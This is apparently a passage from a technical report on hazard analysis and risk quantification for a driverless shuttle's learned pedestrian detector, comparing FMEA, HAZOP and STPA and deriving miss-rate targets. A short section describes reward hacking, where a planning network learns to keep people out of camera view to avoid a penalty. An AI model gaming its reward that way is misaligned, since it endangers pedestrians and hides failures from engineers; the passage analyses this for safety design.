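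Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) lists its steps. The analysts define the losses and hazards they want to prevent, draw the control structure (who commands what, and what feedback comes back), identify unsafe commands, and write scenarios that explain how each could come about. A command can be unsafe in four ways:

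- Nobody gives it when it is needed.
- Somebody gives it when it does harm.
- It comes too early, too late or out of order.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon.

STPA assumes that components can cause an accident by the way they interact, even if none of them has failed.

The table applies all three methods to the shuttle's detector. The entries are illustrative.

| What the detector reports | FMEA: a part failure that could cause it | HAZOP: guide word | STPA: the unsafe command that may follow |
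|---|---|---|---|
| Person missed | The image freezes | No | No brake command |
| Person seen late | An overheated processor skips frames | Late | Brake command too late |
| Person placed wrongly | A knock tilts the camera | More or less (distance), reverse (direction) | Brake command too late |
| Person classed as an object | A failed lens heater leaves the image misted | Other than | No brake command, because posts don't step into the road |
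| Person flickers between frames | A loose cable drops frames | Intermittent | Brake command stops too soon |
| Person reported where there is none | A cracked lens throws reflections | As well as | Brake command on a clear road |

A careful team could fill in most of this table with any of the methods, but each method leads the team to look in different places. With FMEA, the engineers go through the lens heater, the cable and the processor one by one. In a HAZOP, they might write "camera fault" and move on, and never learn that the heater has no warning light.

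HAZOP helps most when no part is faulty. In low sun, the detector may miss a person, place the person a few metres too far away or lose them in every third frame. An FMEA of the hardware does not list these errors, because no hardware has failed. Analysts using STPA could stop at "the brake command comes too late because the detector's information was wrong", but HAZOP's guide words lead them to ask how it was wrong.

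STPA has an advantage when no single output is wrong. Suppose the planning software brakes only for an object that keeps the same label for half a second, so that the shuttle doesn't brake for shadows. A woman wheels her bicycle over the crossing. The detector finds her in every frame from 40 m away, but its label switches between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" every 0.3 seconds. The shuttle needs 13 m to stop from 30 km/h, which leaves 27 m, or about 3.2 seconds, to start braking. If the labels keep alternating for longer than that, the shuttle will hit her. Both labels are acceptable and the rule is sensible, so an analyst who checks each part against its own requirements will probably miss the hazard. An analyst using STPA would ask why the brake command might come too late, and has a good chance of noticing how the labels and the rule combine.

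In 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) describes how the car's software repeatedly reclassified her and discarded the history of her movement each time. At one point, it predicted that she would move along the left-turn lanes, although she was crossing the road.

### Guide words for a camera

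Molloy and McDermid adapted HAZOP for perception. They look for states in which the vehicle's picture of its surroundings differs significantly from reality. Small differences are unavoidable because the picture always lags a little and sensors have limited resolution. They dropped "before" and "after" from the eleven classical guide words and added "intermittent", for an object that appears in some images but not in others.

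They illustrate the guide words with real mistakes. A Tesla displayed a cloud formation as a crossing truck ("as well as"), and another identified the moon as an amber traffic light ("other than"). A system meant to find the painted centre lines of runways also picked up the joints in the concrete ("more"). For "late", they cite the Tempe crash, in which they say the system identified the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, 1.2 seconds before impact.

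A perception error isn't always dangerous. The truck in the sky would have disappeared as the car drove on, but a car that slows for the moon may be hit from behind. In another example, a detector missed several people at a crossing, one of them partly hidden by a person it had found. Molloy and McDermid consider this behaviour arguably still safe, because the detector found the pedestrian most exposed to the traffic. Analysts therefore need to know the situation and how the rest of the vehicle uses the information.

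Their worked tables cover automated lane centring with a camera and adaptive cruise control with radar, on motorways, main roads and town streets. The consequences vary usefully with the type of road. A car that loses the lane markings drifts across traffic lanes on a motorway, but into oncoming traffic on a main road. The causes, however, are nearly the same in row after row: a broken camera, data out of range, environmental factors and "incorrect interpretation of camera data". Only the last of these covers the learned component. Long tables are also prone to copying errors, and in one row the guide word is "less" while the deviation is "more than actual".

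Molloy and McDermid argue that even competent designers can miss such problems, because the problems are turning up in vehicles already on the road. They concede that the tables treat one kind of sensor at a time, have no column for the vehicle's operating mode, and leave out failures that affect several sensors together. The last omission would be serious for the shuttle, since heavy rain can impair both the camera and a laser scanner.

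### From an unsafe command to low sun

"Incorrect interpretation of camera data" is too vague for engineers to know what to test. One way to make it more specific is to identify the conditions outside the component that provoke the error. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) did this for a driverless car in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (roughly, finding the triggering conditions of hazards in the intended function by STPA).

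The team started with a single hazard, that the car comes too close to a pedestrian, which could happen if the car failed to brake to a standstill or left its lane. From these two cases they derived 14 unsafe commands. They set aside two that involved mistakes by a remote operator, and the remaining 12 led to 103 loss scenarios. They excluded 48 of these, mostly because they came from faults in control units or communication networks. For the other 55, they looked for causes in the car's surroundings and settled on 18 triggering conditions. Some conditions appeared in more than 40 scenarios, and some scenarios had up to 14 possible triggers.

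One scenario the analysis identified involves low sun. The car reacts too late because its perception system supplies wrong information, and the sun may have dazzled a sensor that isn't robust enough. An experienced engineer would have thought of low sun without any method, but the analysis also records how the sun is connected to a named weakness, a command and a hazard. After a change of sensor, the team can use that record to see which scenarios to reconsider.

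Graubohm and colleagues point out that STPA does little to find hazards, because its first step is to write them down. They criticise several publications that present STPA as a way to discover hazards. They also found the next step critical, because if the team had forgotten that a car can hit someone by leaving its lane, it would also have missed every command and trigger specific to that behaviour. The six deviations in vehicle motion are a useful check on this step, since one of them is "turns when it shouldn't".

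Other researchers had complained that STPA turns into random brainstorming because it gives so little guidance. Graubohm and colleagues agree that it gives little guidance but found the search for causes systematic. They leave open how to check whether such an analysis is thorough, and whether it scales beyond one hazard.

### Back to the training data

Another way to explain the wrong output is to examine how the detector was developed. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) proposes HILLS, which applies HAZOP at three levels: the whole system, the development of the learned model, and the inside of the model. The paper tries the method on an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a learned object detector to find its dock.

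At the system level, the guide word "no" applied to the camera data describes a loss of that data, which can make the vehicle follow an erratic course. Engineers can guard against this with acoustic guidance. At the development level, "wrong" applied to labelling describes mistakes by the people drawing the boxes, which can lead to low accuracy. Qi and colleagues call this a latent hazard because a bad label cannot damage anything until the vehicle acts on the result. They also introduce the guide word "perturbed" for data that an attacker has altered. Inside the model, they consider the layers that extract features from the image, where an unsuitable setting may discard details.

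For the shuttle, the development level would be the most useful. Applying "incomplete" to data collection leads analysts to ask whether anybody took photographs on the eastbound stretch in October. The level inside the model gives weaker results. Some of its entries are general advice, such as adding layers or choosing a suitable learning rate, and the case study doesn't measure how such changes would affect the vehicle. Qi and colleagues let analysts skip this level if every hazard at the higher levels has been dealt with.

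The links between levels are also unfinished. The method connects entries that share a guide word, which works only if the analysts chose the same word for related problems. The alternative is a network of probabilities, but the published network contains invented figures.

Several of the same researchers then extended STPA in a similar way. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned components. Its summary table shows that 29 modelled only the system in operation. None looked inside a learned model. The researchers' own version, DeepSTPA, adds the developers to the control structure, so that the analysis can treat a developer's decision as an unsafe command. They tested it on an emergency braking system that learns by trial and error, and one of the first entries in the analysis was an incomplete reward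 function.

DeepSTPA's developers rate ordinary STPA as finding hazards "partially" and DeepSTPA as finding them "comprehensively", though DeepSTPA takes more time and effort. The comparison is weak evidence because they rated their own method, and the baseline was an earlier analysis with far fewer boxes in its diagram. A larger diagram gives analysts more commands to question. Neither this study nor the HILLS study checked its results against an independently compiled list of hazards.

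Later work has applied STPA well beyond cars. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) uses it for a robot in breast screening, on the grounds that many safety problems now come from unsafe interactions between components that work correctly. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) proposes it for the most capable general-purpose models. It cites a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in an online service. Google judged that finding them at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, although the judgement was made in hindsight and concerned reliability, not injuries.

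The effort required is a recurring complaint. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) calls STPA labour-intensive and explores using language models to help. A comparison of hazard analysis methods applied to emergency brakes, cited in the HILLS paper, found HAZOP easier to carry out and explain. For the shuttle's detector, a sensible order would be HAZOP on the list of boxes, then STPA on the brake and restart commands, then FMEA on the hardware that feeds them.

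### Does a learned component fail like any other?

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) and Khlaaf appear to contradict each other about FMEA. The 2017 paper concludes that the standard's existing advice on failure analysis still applies to a learned component because such a component, like most software, fails by giving a wrong output for some input. The only addition it recommends is tools to find the faults peculiar to machine learning.

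Khlaaf holds that FMEA and similar hardware techniques don't suit AI systems. These techniques are meant for cases where parts fail at random and engineers know the average time between failures. Software and learned models fail systematically instead, and the size of learned models also makes their behaviour harder to predict.

Some of this dispute is about what "failure mode" means. The 2017 paper describes a component from outside, where "wrong output" covers everything that can go wrong. Khlaaf uses "failure mode" for the many ways a failure can show itself, and expects AI systems to have unfamiliar ones. Molloy and McDermid's guide words are compatible with both uses. "Late" and "intermittent" outputs are both wrong outputs, but they call for different remedies, so it is useful for engineers to list them separately.

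A list of failures doesn't have to assume that they are random, either. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) reports that a learned model fits "very smoothly" into an FMEA of a clinical process. It reduces the causes of a faulty prediction to three: a hardware failure, an unstable model and an improper input. This shows that a team can complete an FMEA for a learned model, but not that doing so helps the team find the dangerous cases. In the shuttle's FMEA, low sun, a bear costume and a reflection in the bus shelter would all be listed as "improper input". An FMEA also requires an estimate of how often each failure occurs, which is difficult to make when errors depend on the scene.

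The main disagreement is over whether analysing a system part by part is enough. Khlaaf argues that FMEA misses failures that emerge only from the whole system, and wants it used within a broader analysis that includes techniques such as STPA. The case of the woman with the bicycle supports this view, because it contains no failed part to enter in the FMEA form. Khlaaf still lists FMEA as a method for hardware components. The objection would go too far if it put people off FMEA altogether, since the shuttle's cable and lens heater do wear out and the detector depends on both. The 2017 paper doesn't confine hazards to failures, and proposes that ISO widen its definition of a hazard.

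### Hazards without a wrong output

The wider definition would cover cases such as a driver who stops paying attention because the car seems so capable. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* considers it too simple to call this foreseeable misuse, which ISO 26262 already addresses. Drivers also lose skill as the car does more of the work, so even a conscientious driver may respond badly in an emergency.

Molloy and McDermid describe a driver who used a water bottle to simulate a hand on the wheel of a Peugeot 508, sat in the back and boasted that the bottle was driving. The car left the motorway and ran onto the verge. They think it is neither reasonable nor ethical to expect a driver to supervise automated lane keeping. The system's perception is better than a person's in some respects and worse in others, so drivers can't predict where it will fail, and a software update may change its behaviour overnight.

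The shuttle has no driver, but a remote operator approves each restart after an emergency stop. In STPA, the operator and the planning software are both controllers, and approving a restart while the lens is still wet is an unsafe command. The operator might give that command because 200 earlier restarts went well and they no longer look closely at the picture. Neither HAZOP on the detector's boxes nor FMEA on its parts would reveal this. Pedestrians may also step out because the shuttle always stops, but an STPA covers this only if the analysts include pedestrians in the diagram.

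A learned component can also do harm by pursuing its reward successfully, as the car did when it avoided its penalty by no longer sensing how close it was. The shuttle could have a planning network that lost points whenever the detector reported a person within a metre. That network might learn to take bends so that people at the kerb fell outside the camera's view, and the detector would correctly report nobody in the picture.

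*An Analysis of ISO 26262* traces this kind of behaviour to a fault in the reward and concludes that the standard already covers it. That classification is reasonable, but it doesn't help anyone find the fault. An STPA that begins with the finished vehicle leaves out the decision about how to award points, which DeepSTPA treats as a command by the developer. Qi and colleagues suggest asking whether the reward omits a goal. The shuttle's engineers would also have to ask what measures the distance. If the camera does, the network can influence its own score, and a laser scanner at the roadside would prevent that.

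## Rating risk when there is no driver and errors are not random

After listing the hazardous events, the engineers rate each one for severity, exposure and controllability. ISO 26262 defines these ratings for vehicles with a driver and for parts that work until they break. The shuttle has no driver, and its detector can miss a person even when nothing in it is broken, so all three ratings are harder to assign.

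### The three ratings on a driverless shuttle

Driving automation has six levels. From Level 0 to Level 2, the driver has to step in when something goes wrong. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, but a user must be ready to take over. The shuttle is a Level 4 vehicle, and from Level 4 upwards, according to ISO, the system has to provide its own fallback.

A driver greatly simplifies the analysis. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lane-keeping assistant. If it wrenches the steering wheel round, no driver can correct it, which calls for ASIL D, but a simple limit on the steering force prevents this. Drivers can easily correct a gentle drift, so the drift is rated C1 and usually ends up as QM. The developers then only need to show acceptable performance, such as one failure to keep the lane in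 1,000 hours, which they can do on the road.

Without a driver to correct it, the gentle drift can kill too. Nearly every serious event gets a controllability rating of C3, so the rating no longer distinguishes between them. Some controllability remains, because a pedestrian may jump clear and the driver of a car behind may brake in time. But this depends on who is in the way, since a blind person at the crossing may not notice that the shuttle isn't slowing down.

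Exposure is a rating of how often a situation occurs. That is enough for a worn cable, which breaks regardless of who is crossing, but the detector's errors depend on the scene. The engineers therefore need to know both how often people cross and how often they cross against a low sun, and probably nobody has counted the latter. Changes to the operational design domain (ODD) affect both numbers.

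Werling and colleagues leave triggering conditions out of the first rating and include only the conditions that affect the consequences of hazardous behaviour, because the list of situations would otherwise become unmanageable. This also avoids the over-narrow situations that Becker and colleagues warn against. For example, "a person crosses against low sun" would drop from ASIL D to B if it were rated on its own as E2. Somebody still has to count the triggering conditions later. The two kinds of condition also overlap, since rain both shortens the camera's range and lengthens the stopping distance.

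Developers can measure exposure for ordinary traffic. *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment*, by Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, reports 6,316 cut-ins by other vehicles in more than 110,000 km of motorway driving in Europe, or about one every 17 km. The most common gap was 0.65 seconds in the Netherlands and 0.85 seconds in Germany, though only 161 of the cases were German. The paper describes each case by speeds and gaps, variables that someone had to choose beforehand. A similar survey of the shuttle's route would count the people who cross, but it would show how many wear a dark coat in front of a dark hedge only if someone had decided to record clothing and background.

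Op den Camp and colleagues also warn against assessing only the situations that look critical, because a scene that one system handles easily can be critical for another. The warning applies strongly to a learned detector, which may fail in a scene that no human driver would find difficult.

The same hazard can vary in severity, depending on how much the shuttle slows before it hits someone. With the braking figures used earlier, a shuttle travelling at 30 km/h hits a person at about 9 km/h if it detects them 12 m away, 17 km/h at 10 m, and 27 km/h at 6 m. Werling and colleagues therefore record the distance at which a sensor detects an object instead of scoring each detection as a pass or a fail, since even a late detection can greatly reduce the speed of a collision.

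The shuttle's behaviour after the impact also affects how severe the harm is. When something goes wrong, its default response is to drive slowly to the next bus stop. If it misclassifies the impact as a bump against the kerb and drives on with a person underneath, it can turn an injury into a death.

Engineers also cannot assume that severity is unrelated to detection errors. Werling and colleagues observe that long trucks can be hard to track and that hitting one has different consequences from hitting a car. Combining an average error rate with an average injury rate would hide this connection.

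### An ASIL is not an error rate

Failing to brake for a person is rated ASIL D, but engineers can't work out from that rating how many people the detector may miss, because the level prescribes methods rather than an allowed miss rate. For ASIL B software that compares sensor readings, for example, Werling and colleagues mention automatic code analysis and tests that run every statement and branch, neither of which produces a miss rate.

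IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 is derived, assigns a range of failure rates to each safety integrity level. The range is 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour for the highest level and 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for the lowest. ISO 26262 gives such numbers only for random hardware failures.

An example from Werling and colleagues shows that an ASIL can make a requirement look much less strict than a target rate does. They assume that a car in a motorway traffic jam meets a stationary vehicle partly blocking its lane once in 50 hours, that a car that doesn't react always crashes, and that one crash in ten is fatal. Without any protection, the result is 2 × 10⁻³ fatal crashes per hour. If the developers allow 10⁻⁹ fatal crashes per hour from this scenario, the system may fail in only one of every 2 million encounters. The same event, rated S3, E2 and C3, is only ASIL B. A developer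 who saw only that rating would not know that a single sensor could hardly be good enough.

Under ISO 26262, developers are also expected to correct every error they find. Werling and colleagues consider this unworkable for perception, because if a system must locate every pedestrian within 50 m to the nearest metre, enough testing will always reveal a case where it fails.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) concludes that safety claims about learned components have to be probabilistic. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) also calls for statistical arguments about remaining failures, but adds that engineers must understand their causes. ISO 21448 allows such arguments because, as The Engineer's *Taking a statistical approach to driverless car safety standards* points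 out, it does not use ASILs and leaves each project to set its own acceptance criteria.

### Estimating the harm rate

Instead of a letter, the engineers can estimate how often the shuttle will hurt someone:

Harm rate = encounters per hour × share with the triggering condition × chance of a hazardous output × chance that nobody averts the harm

Suppose that the shuttle has to brake for a person twice an hour and that 1 per cent of these people are standing against a low sun. In one such encounter out of 1,000, the detector misses the person during the whole approach, and in half of those cases the person doesn't get out of the way. The harm rate is 2 × 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 10⁻⁵ per hour. If the target for all harm of this kind is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the shuttle is a hundred times too dangerous. (All these figures are illustrative.)

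A rate this low is hard to notice from experience. A shuttle that runs 17 hours a day would hurt someone in this way about once in 16 years, so the operator of a single shuttle could easily think it was safe. A hundred such shuttles would hurt about six people a year.

The engineers consider two remedies. They could keep the shuttle off the eastbound stretch when the sun is low, which might cut the share of low-sun encounters from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. They could also add a laser scanner that triggers the brakes by itself. The scanner's benefit depends on how often it misses the same people as the camera.

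| Measure | Harm rate per hour |
|---|---|
| None | 10⁻⁵ |
| Narrower ODD | 10⁻⁶ |
| Scanner that misses 1 per cent of the people the camera misses | 10⁻⁷ |
| Scanner that misses 20 per cent of the people the camera misses | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Narrower ODD and the 1 per cent scanner | 10⁻⁸ |
| Narrower ODD and the 20 per cent scanner | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The scanner's overall miss rate isn't enough to choose between these rows. It may miss only 1 per cent of all pedestrians but 20 per cent of those the camera misses, for instance if both have trouble with people half hidden behind a hedge.

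The table also covers only low sun. If the camera misses one person in a million in the other 99 per cent of encounters, these add 2 × 0.99 × 10⁻⁶ × 0.5, or about 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is ten times the target. Without the scanner, the shuttle would exceed the target even if it never drove in low sun. Op den Camp and colleagues therefore add up the risk over all categories of scenario, and also want to include the occasions when a vehicle leaves its ODD unintentionally. The shuttle would do that if it drove in low sun because its clock was wrong.

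Werling and colleagues use a similar formula. They multiply the rate of a scenario by the chances of hazardous behaviour, of a collision and of an injury. The rate replaces exposure, the chance of a collision replaces controllability, and the chance of an injury replaces severity. For situations that last, such as following a lorry, they use the share of driving time and the number of failures per hour instead. Engineers can also work backwards from a target. To reach 10⁻⁷ per hour in low sun without either remedy, the shuttle's detector can miss at most one person in 100,000. Engineers can start from that figure when they set requirements for the model.

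### Why errors can't simply be multiplied

The chance of 0.001 in the example refers to a whole encounter, but testers often measure a detector frame by frame. Suppose the camera takes ten frames while the shuttle still has time to stop, and the detector has a 0.1 chance of missing the person in each frame. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing the person in all ten frames is 0.1¹⁰ = 10⁻¹⁰, which is negligible.

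But the ten frames show the same person in the same coat against the same sun. If one cause affects all of them, a detector that misses the person in the first frame also misses them in the other nine, and the chance of missing the person in all ten is close to 0.1. A test report that gives only the miss rate per image would be identical whether the misses were independent or shared a cause, although the risk differs by a factor of a billion.

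Most real detectors probably fall in between. Even if only 1 per cent of missed frames come from approaches where the detector misses every frame, the chance of missing the person altogether is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. This is the figure in the shuttle example, and it is ten million times higher than the result of assuming that misses are independent.

Engineers can count failed encounters instead of failed frames, though they then need many more recorded sequences. They can also use a bound that holds even for the worst kind of dependence between errors. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) does this, noting that developers know little about how successive errors on the same obstacle depend on one another. In its example, a car meets fewer than 0.01 objects per kilometre and makes a dangerous error on fewer than one in 1,000 of them, so it has fewer than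 one collision per 100,000 km. Because the doubts about the two inputs add up, developers who are 97.5 per cent confident in each can be only 95 per cent confident in the result.

The same problem affects safeguards that look separate on a diagram. Werling and colleagues point out that radar and laser scanners both sometimes have difficulty distinguishing a stationary object from its background. In another of their examples, a car loses steering control on a slippery road and is supposed to brake to a safe stop, but the road also impairs braking.

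Koopman and Widen (2024) extend the argument to whole fleets in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*. Human drivers rarely all make the same mistake at once, but a defective software update or a power cut that turns off traffic lights can affect hundreds of automated cars at the same time. Such shared causes do not necessarily raise the average harm rate, but they make a clean record less reassuring because a fleet-wide failure may not have happened yet.

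### How far a vehicle would have to drive

Testing the complete vehicle on the road avoids assumptions about frames and sensors. The developers only need to count collisions, but they must drive the vehicle a very long way.

If collisions occur independently and on average once every *m* kilometres, the chance of driving *d* kilometres without one is e^(−*d*/*m*). To be 95 per cent confident that a vehicle averages more than *m* kilometres between collisions, testers must drive it without a collision for a distance that a vehicle averaging exactly *m* would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing collision-free. Setting e^(−*d*/*m*) = 0.05 gives *d* = −ln(0.05) × *m*, or about 3*m*.

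To show that it meets a target of one collision in 3.85 million km, the vehicle has to drive about 11.5 million km without a collision. Burton and colleagues report 11.6 million, and the difference may be due to rounding. The shuttle covers about 100,000 km a year, so it would need 115 years. If it has one collision along the way, the required distance rises to about 18 million km.

Demonstrating safety takes more miles when the required confidence is higher or the harm is rarer. *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2020) cites an estimate by Smith that a car must drive 725,000 miles without a crash to show, with 99 per cent confidence, that it crashes less often than a human driver. If only fatal crashes count, it needs 300 million miles. Koopman and Widen give the American average as one death in 74 million miles, so showing a lower rate with 95 per cent confidence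 would take about 222 million miles without a death. Waymo's fleet had driven more than 200 million miles by August 2026, so the largest operator can now cover such distances, but a town with one shuttle still cannot.

The calculation also assumes that nothing changes. In a mailing-list discussion, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) dismissed an influential version of the argument by RAND Corporation researchers as resting on simplistic assumptions. Strigini (2025) defended it as ordinary statistical inference, provided that the vehicle and the way people use it stay the same. Retraining the detector or adding a new stretch of route breaks that condition. Strigini's conclusion still holds despite this objection, because allowing for such changes makes the kilometres already driven weaker evidence.

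Developers could reduce the amount of road testing needed by combining it with other evidence, such as knowledge of the design. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) describes how to do this in a statistically sound way as an open question and proposes one method.

### BMW's Level 3 framework

BMW combined the two kinds of evidence for its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away from the road. Werling, who works for BMW, and three co-authors from outside the company describe the framework behind the system's development and approval. They chose the numbers in their examples for clarity, so these don't show how safe the car is.

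The framework uses redundancy to reduce the amount of test data needed. In one example, a camera, a radar and a laser scanner each look for a pedestrian, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one, so a single sensor's error can't prevent braking or trigger it falsely. The developers collect 1,000 representative encounters, in which one sensor never misses the pedestrian, another misses once and the third misses twice.

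A sensor with no misses in 1,000 encounters isn't perfect, so the developers estimate each chance of failure as (misses + 1) / (encounters + 2). This gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002. The car fails to brake if at least two sensors miss:

*p* = *p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete car would require about 100,000 stops without a failure. Examining the sensors separately cuts the data needed by a factor of about 100.

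The saving depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. If a shared cause blinds two of them in one encounter out of 10,000, the true chance of failure is about ten times the estimate, but there is a 90 per cent chance that 1,000 encounters will include no such case. A data set large enough for the calculation is therefore too small to check whether the sensors fail independently.

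Werling and colleagues know this, and much of the framework deals with dependence. The developers use different kinds of sensor and train the software for each on separate data. They also run experiments to look for shared causes. In a constructed example with four possible influences on detection distance, a team varies one influence at a time in 100 runs and misses the effect of the angle at which the other vehicle stands. When it tests all 16 combinations in 96 runs, it finds that the angle matters and that its effect depends on speed. For the shuttle, this would mean testing low sun and a wet road together as well as separately.

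The developers put the influences they have found into a network of probabilities and simulate many encounters. In the example of the partly blocked lane, 100,000 simulated encounters give 1.12 × 10⁻⁶ severe or fatal injuries per hour, about seven times the limit for the whole system. The developers therefore limit how much faster the car may travel than the traffic in the next lane, since such obstructions occur when that lane is congested. They reject a lower top speed because customers could then seldom use the system.

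The framework also lets developers accept a risk or drop a function. They accept the risk of a tree falling between two vehicles, which they estimate would cause 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ severe injuries per hour even if the car did not react. They drop automatic lane changes because the sensors could not plausibly meet the required failure rate.

This analysis is more demanding than three ratings and a lookup table, and it shows the developers which improvement would help most. It is less clear that it predicts the number of injuries. Strigini (2021) considers models built up from components very useful for design but not that trustworthy for predicting the behaviour of complex systems, because they require accurate knowledge of too many things. Werling and colleagues write that BMW's cars are performing as expected on the road, but they publish no figures. The car's ODD is also far easier than the shuttle's,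 because the system is for motorways, where pedestrians are rare, and in the paper's simplified version it doesn't drive in the rain.

### How much risk is acceptable

An estimated harm rate can guide a decision only if someone has set how much harm to accept. BMW's framework uses positive risk balance, which requires an automated vehicle to cause less harm than human drivers. A German government ethics commission recommended this rule in 2017. In the example of Werling and colleagues, human drivers cause 150 severe or fatal injuries in a billion hours, so the system must stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour by a safety margin. They apply the rule separately to light, severe and fatal injuries, and leave out collisions that other road users cause and the system can't prevent.

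A comparison with human drivers is fair only if the conditions are similar. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile in Pennsylvania is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest. A new automated car on empty streets in good weather would compare well with an average that includes old cars, snow and drunk drivers. The right comparison for the shuttle would be a sober bus driver on the same 4 km at the same hours. If the engineers exclude heavy rain, they also have to exclude it from the bus driver's record, which makes the target stricter.

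A car can also be safer than average because of equipment that has nothing to do with automation. Koopman and Widen cite data on an automation feature whose early users had an estimated 11 per cent more crashes with it on than with it off. The cars were still said to be much safer than the national average, which included many vehicles without modern safety equipment. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy.

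Koopman and Widen's most serious objection is that a positive risk balance doesn't account for who gets hurt. If the shuttle prevented ten injuries among passengers and caused five among pedestrians, the balance would be positive, even though the pedestrians never agreed to the exchange. The public may also want more than a slight improvement in safety. One study they cite found that people might tolerate a vehicle four to five times as safe as a human driver, but would broadly accept only one a hundred times as safe. Koopman and Widen regard a positive risk balance as necessary but not sufficient.

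Under another rule, developers must reduce risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which usually means continuing until the next improvement would cost far more than it is worth. ISO 21448 mentions this as a possible acceptance criterion. Suppose that a laser scanner costs €5,000 and lowers the shuttle's harm rate from 10⁻⁵ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. Over ten years, or about 62,000 hours, it would prevent about half an injury, which works out to about €10,000 per injury prevented. The operator would have to buy it even if the shuttle was already safer than a bus driver. If the harm rate was already 10⁻⁷ per hour, even a perfect scanner would cost about €800,000 per injury prevented, and the operator could reasonably refuse.

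Simon Burton, who co-wrote *Mind the Gaps*, would rather argue that risk has been reduced as far as is reasonably practicable than pursue an arbitrary statistic. The United Nations rules for automated lane keeping, which Op den Camp and colleagues quote, similarly forbid collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An outsider will find it hard to check what counts as reasonable, because the developer usually estimates both the cost and the benefit of an improvement, and a new technology has little established practice to compare those estimates with. If every remedy is expensive, a test of reasonableness can also leave a high risk in place unless somebody sets an upper limit.

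A quantitative risk norm sets such a limit by fixing in advance how often each class of harm may occur. Developers then divide this allowance among the hazards. BMW's limits for each injury level work similarly. A shared allowance corrects a weakness of the ASIL table, which, as Werling and colleagues observe, treats every hazard the same way no matter how many there are. Under that table, twenty hazards could each be rated just acceptable even if their combined risk is not.

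Someone still has to choose the risk limits. BMW bases its limits on human drivers, so they share the problems of that comparison. Werling and colleagues also mention a principle that takes the lowest natural death rate of any age group, about 2 × 10⁻⁴ a year, and allows a technology to add a twentieth of it. At 400 hours of driving a year, the added risk is 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. At 800 hours it would be half that, so the permitted hourly rate depends on how much people drive.

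Dividing up the allowance is also a matter of judgement. If the engineers allot the whole 10⁻⁷ per hour to people the detector misses, they have nothing left for passengers who fall when the shuttle brakes for a shadow. They also need to reserve part of it for hazards that nobody has identified, and they have no data for working out how much.

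## From a safety goal to requirements on the model and its data

Engineers can't train a detector directly to cause fewer than 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, because the training images contain people and boxes but no injuries. They have to translate the goal into quantities they can measure on images, such as how far away the detector finds a person and how often it may miss one, and then decide which images to collect. Parts of this translation are physics or arithmetic, but for other parts someone has to choose a number, and the result can depend heavily on that choice.

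### From the street to the camera

The shuttle must not strike a person in its path. It may drive at 30 km/h in rain during the day, and on a wet road it needs nearly 16 m to stop from that speed. Suppose that the planning software brakes only after the detector has found a person in five of ten successive frames, so that one stray box doesn't throw standing passengers off balance. At ten frames a second this takes up to a second, in which the shuttle travels 8 m. The detector therefore has to start finding people about 25 m away. (As before, the shuttle's figures are illustrative.)

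This calculation doesn't determine whom the goal covers. The shuttle will hit someone who steps out from behind a van 5 m ahead, however good the detector is. The engineers could slow the shuttle beside parked vans or write an exception into the goal.

To calculate the permitted miss rate, suppose again that the shuttle has to brake for a person twice an hour, and that half of the people it fails to brake for get out of the way. With a target of 10⁻⁷ injuries per hour, it may miss one person in 10 million. If a laser scanner catches 99 of every 100 people the camera misses, the detector may miss one in 100,000. This assumption, for which the engineers probably have little data, relaxes the requirement on the detector a hundredfold.

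### From whole encounters to single frames

Developers usually test a detector image by image, so they also want a limit per image. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, derives one for a system that warns the pilots of a taxiing aircraft about no-entry signs. Pilots look out for the signs anyway, so the safety assessment rates a missing alert as minor, and aviation guidance allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours. A fault tree assigns part of this rate to signs the detector misses. With assumptions about flight length and the number of signs passed, this gives a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

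The camera supplies 12 images while there is still time to warn the crew, and the system confirms a sign if the detector finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the detector misses seven or more. If the detector misses each image independently with probability *p*, the chance of failure is

P(failure) = Σ C(12, *i*) *pⁱ* (1 − *p*)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 7 to 12.

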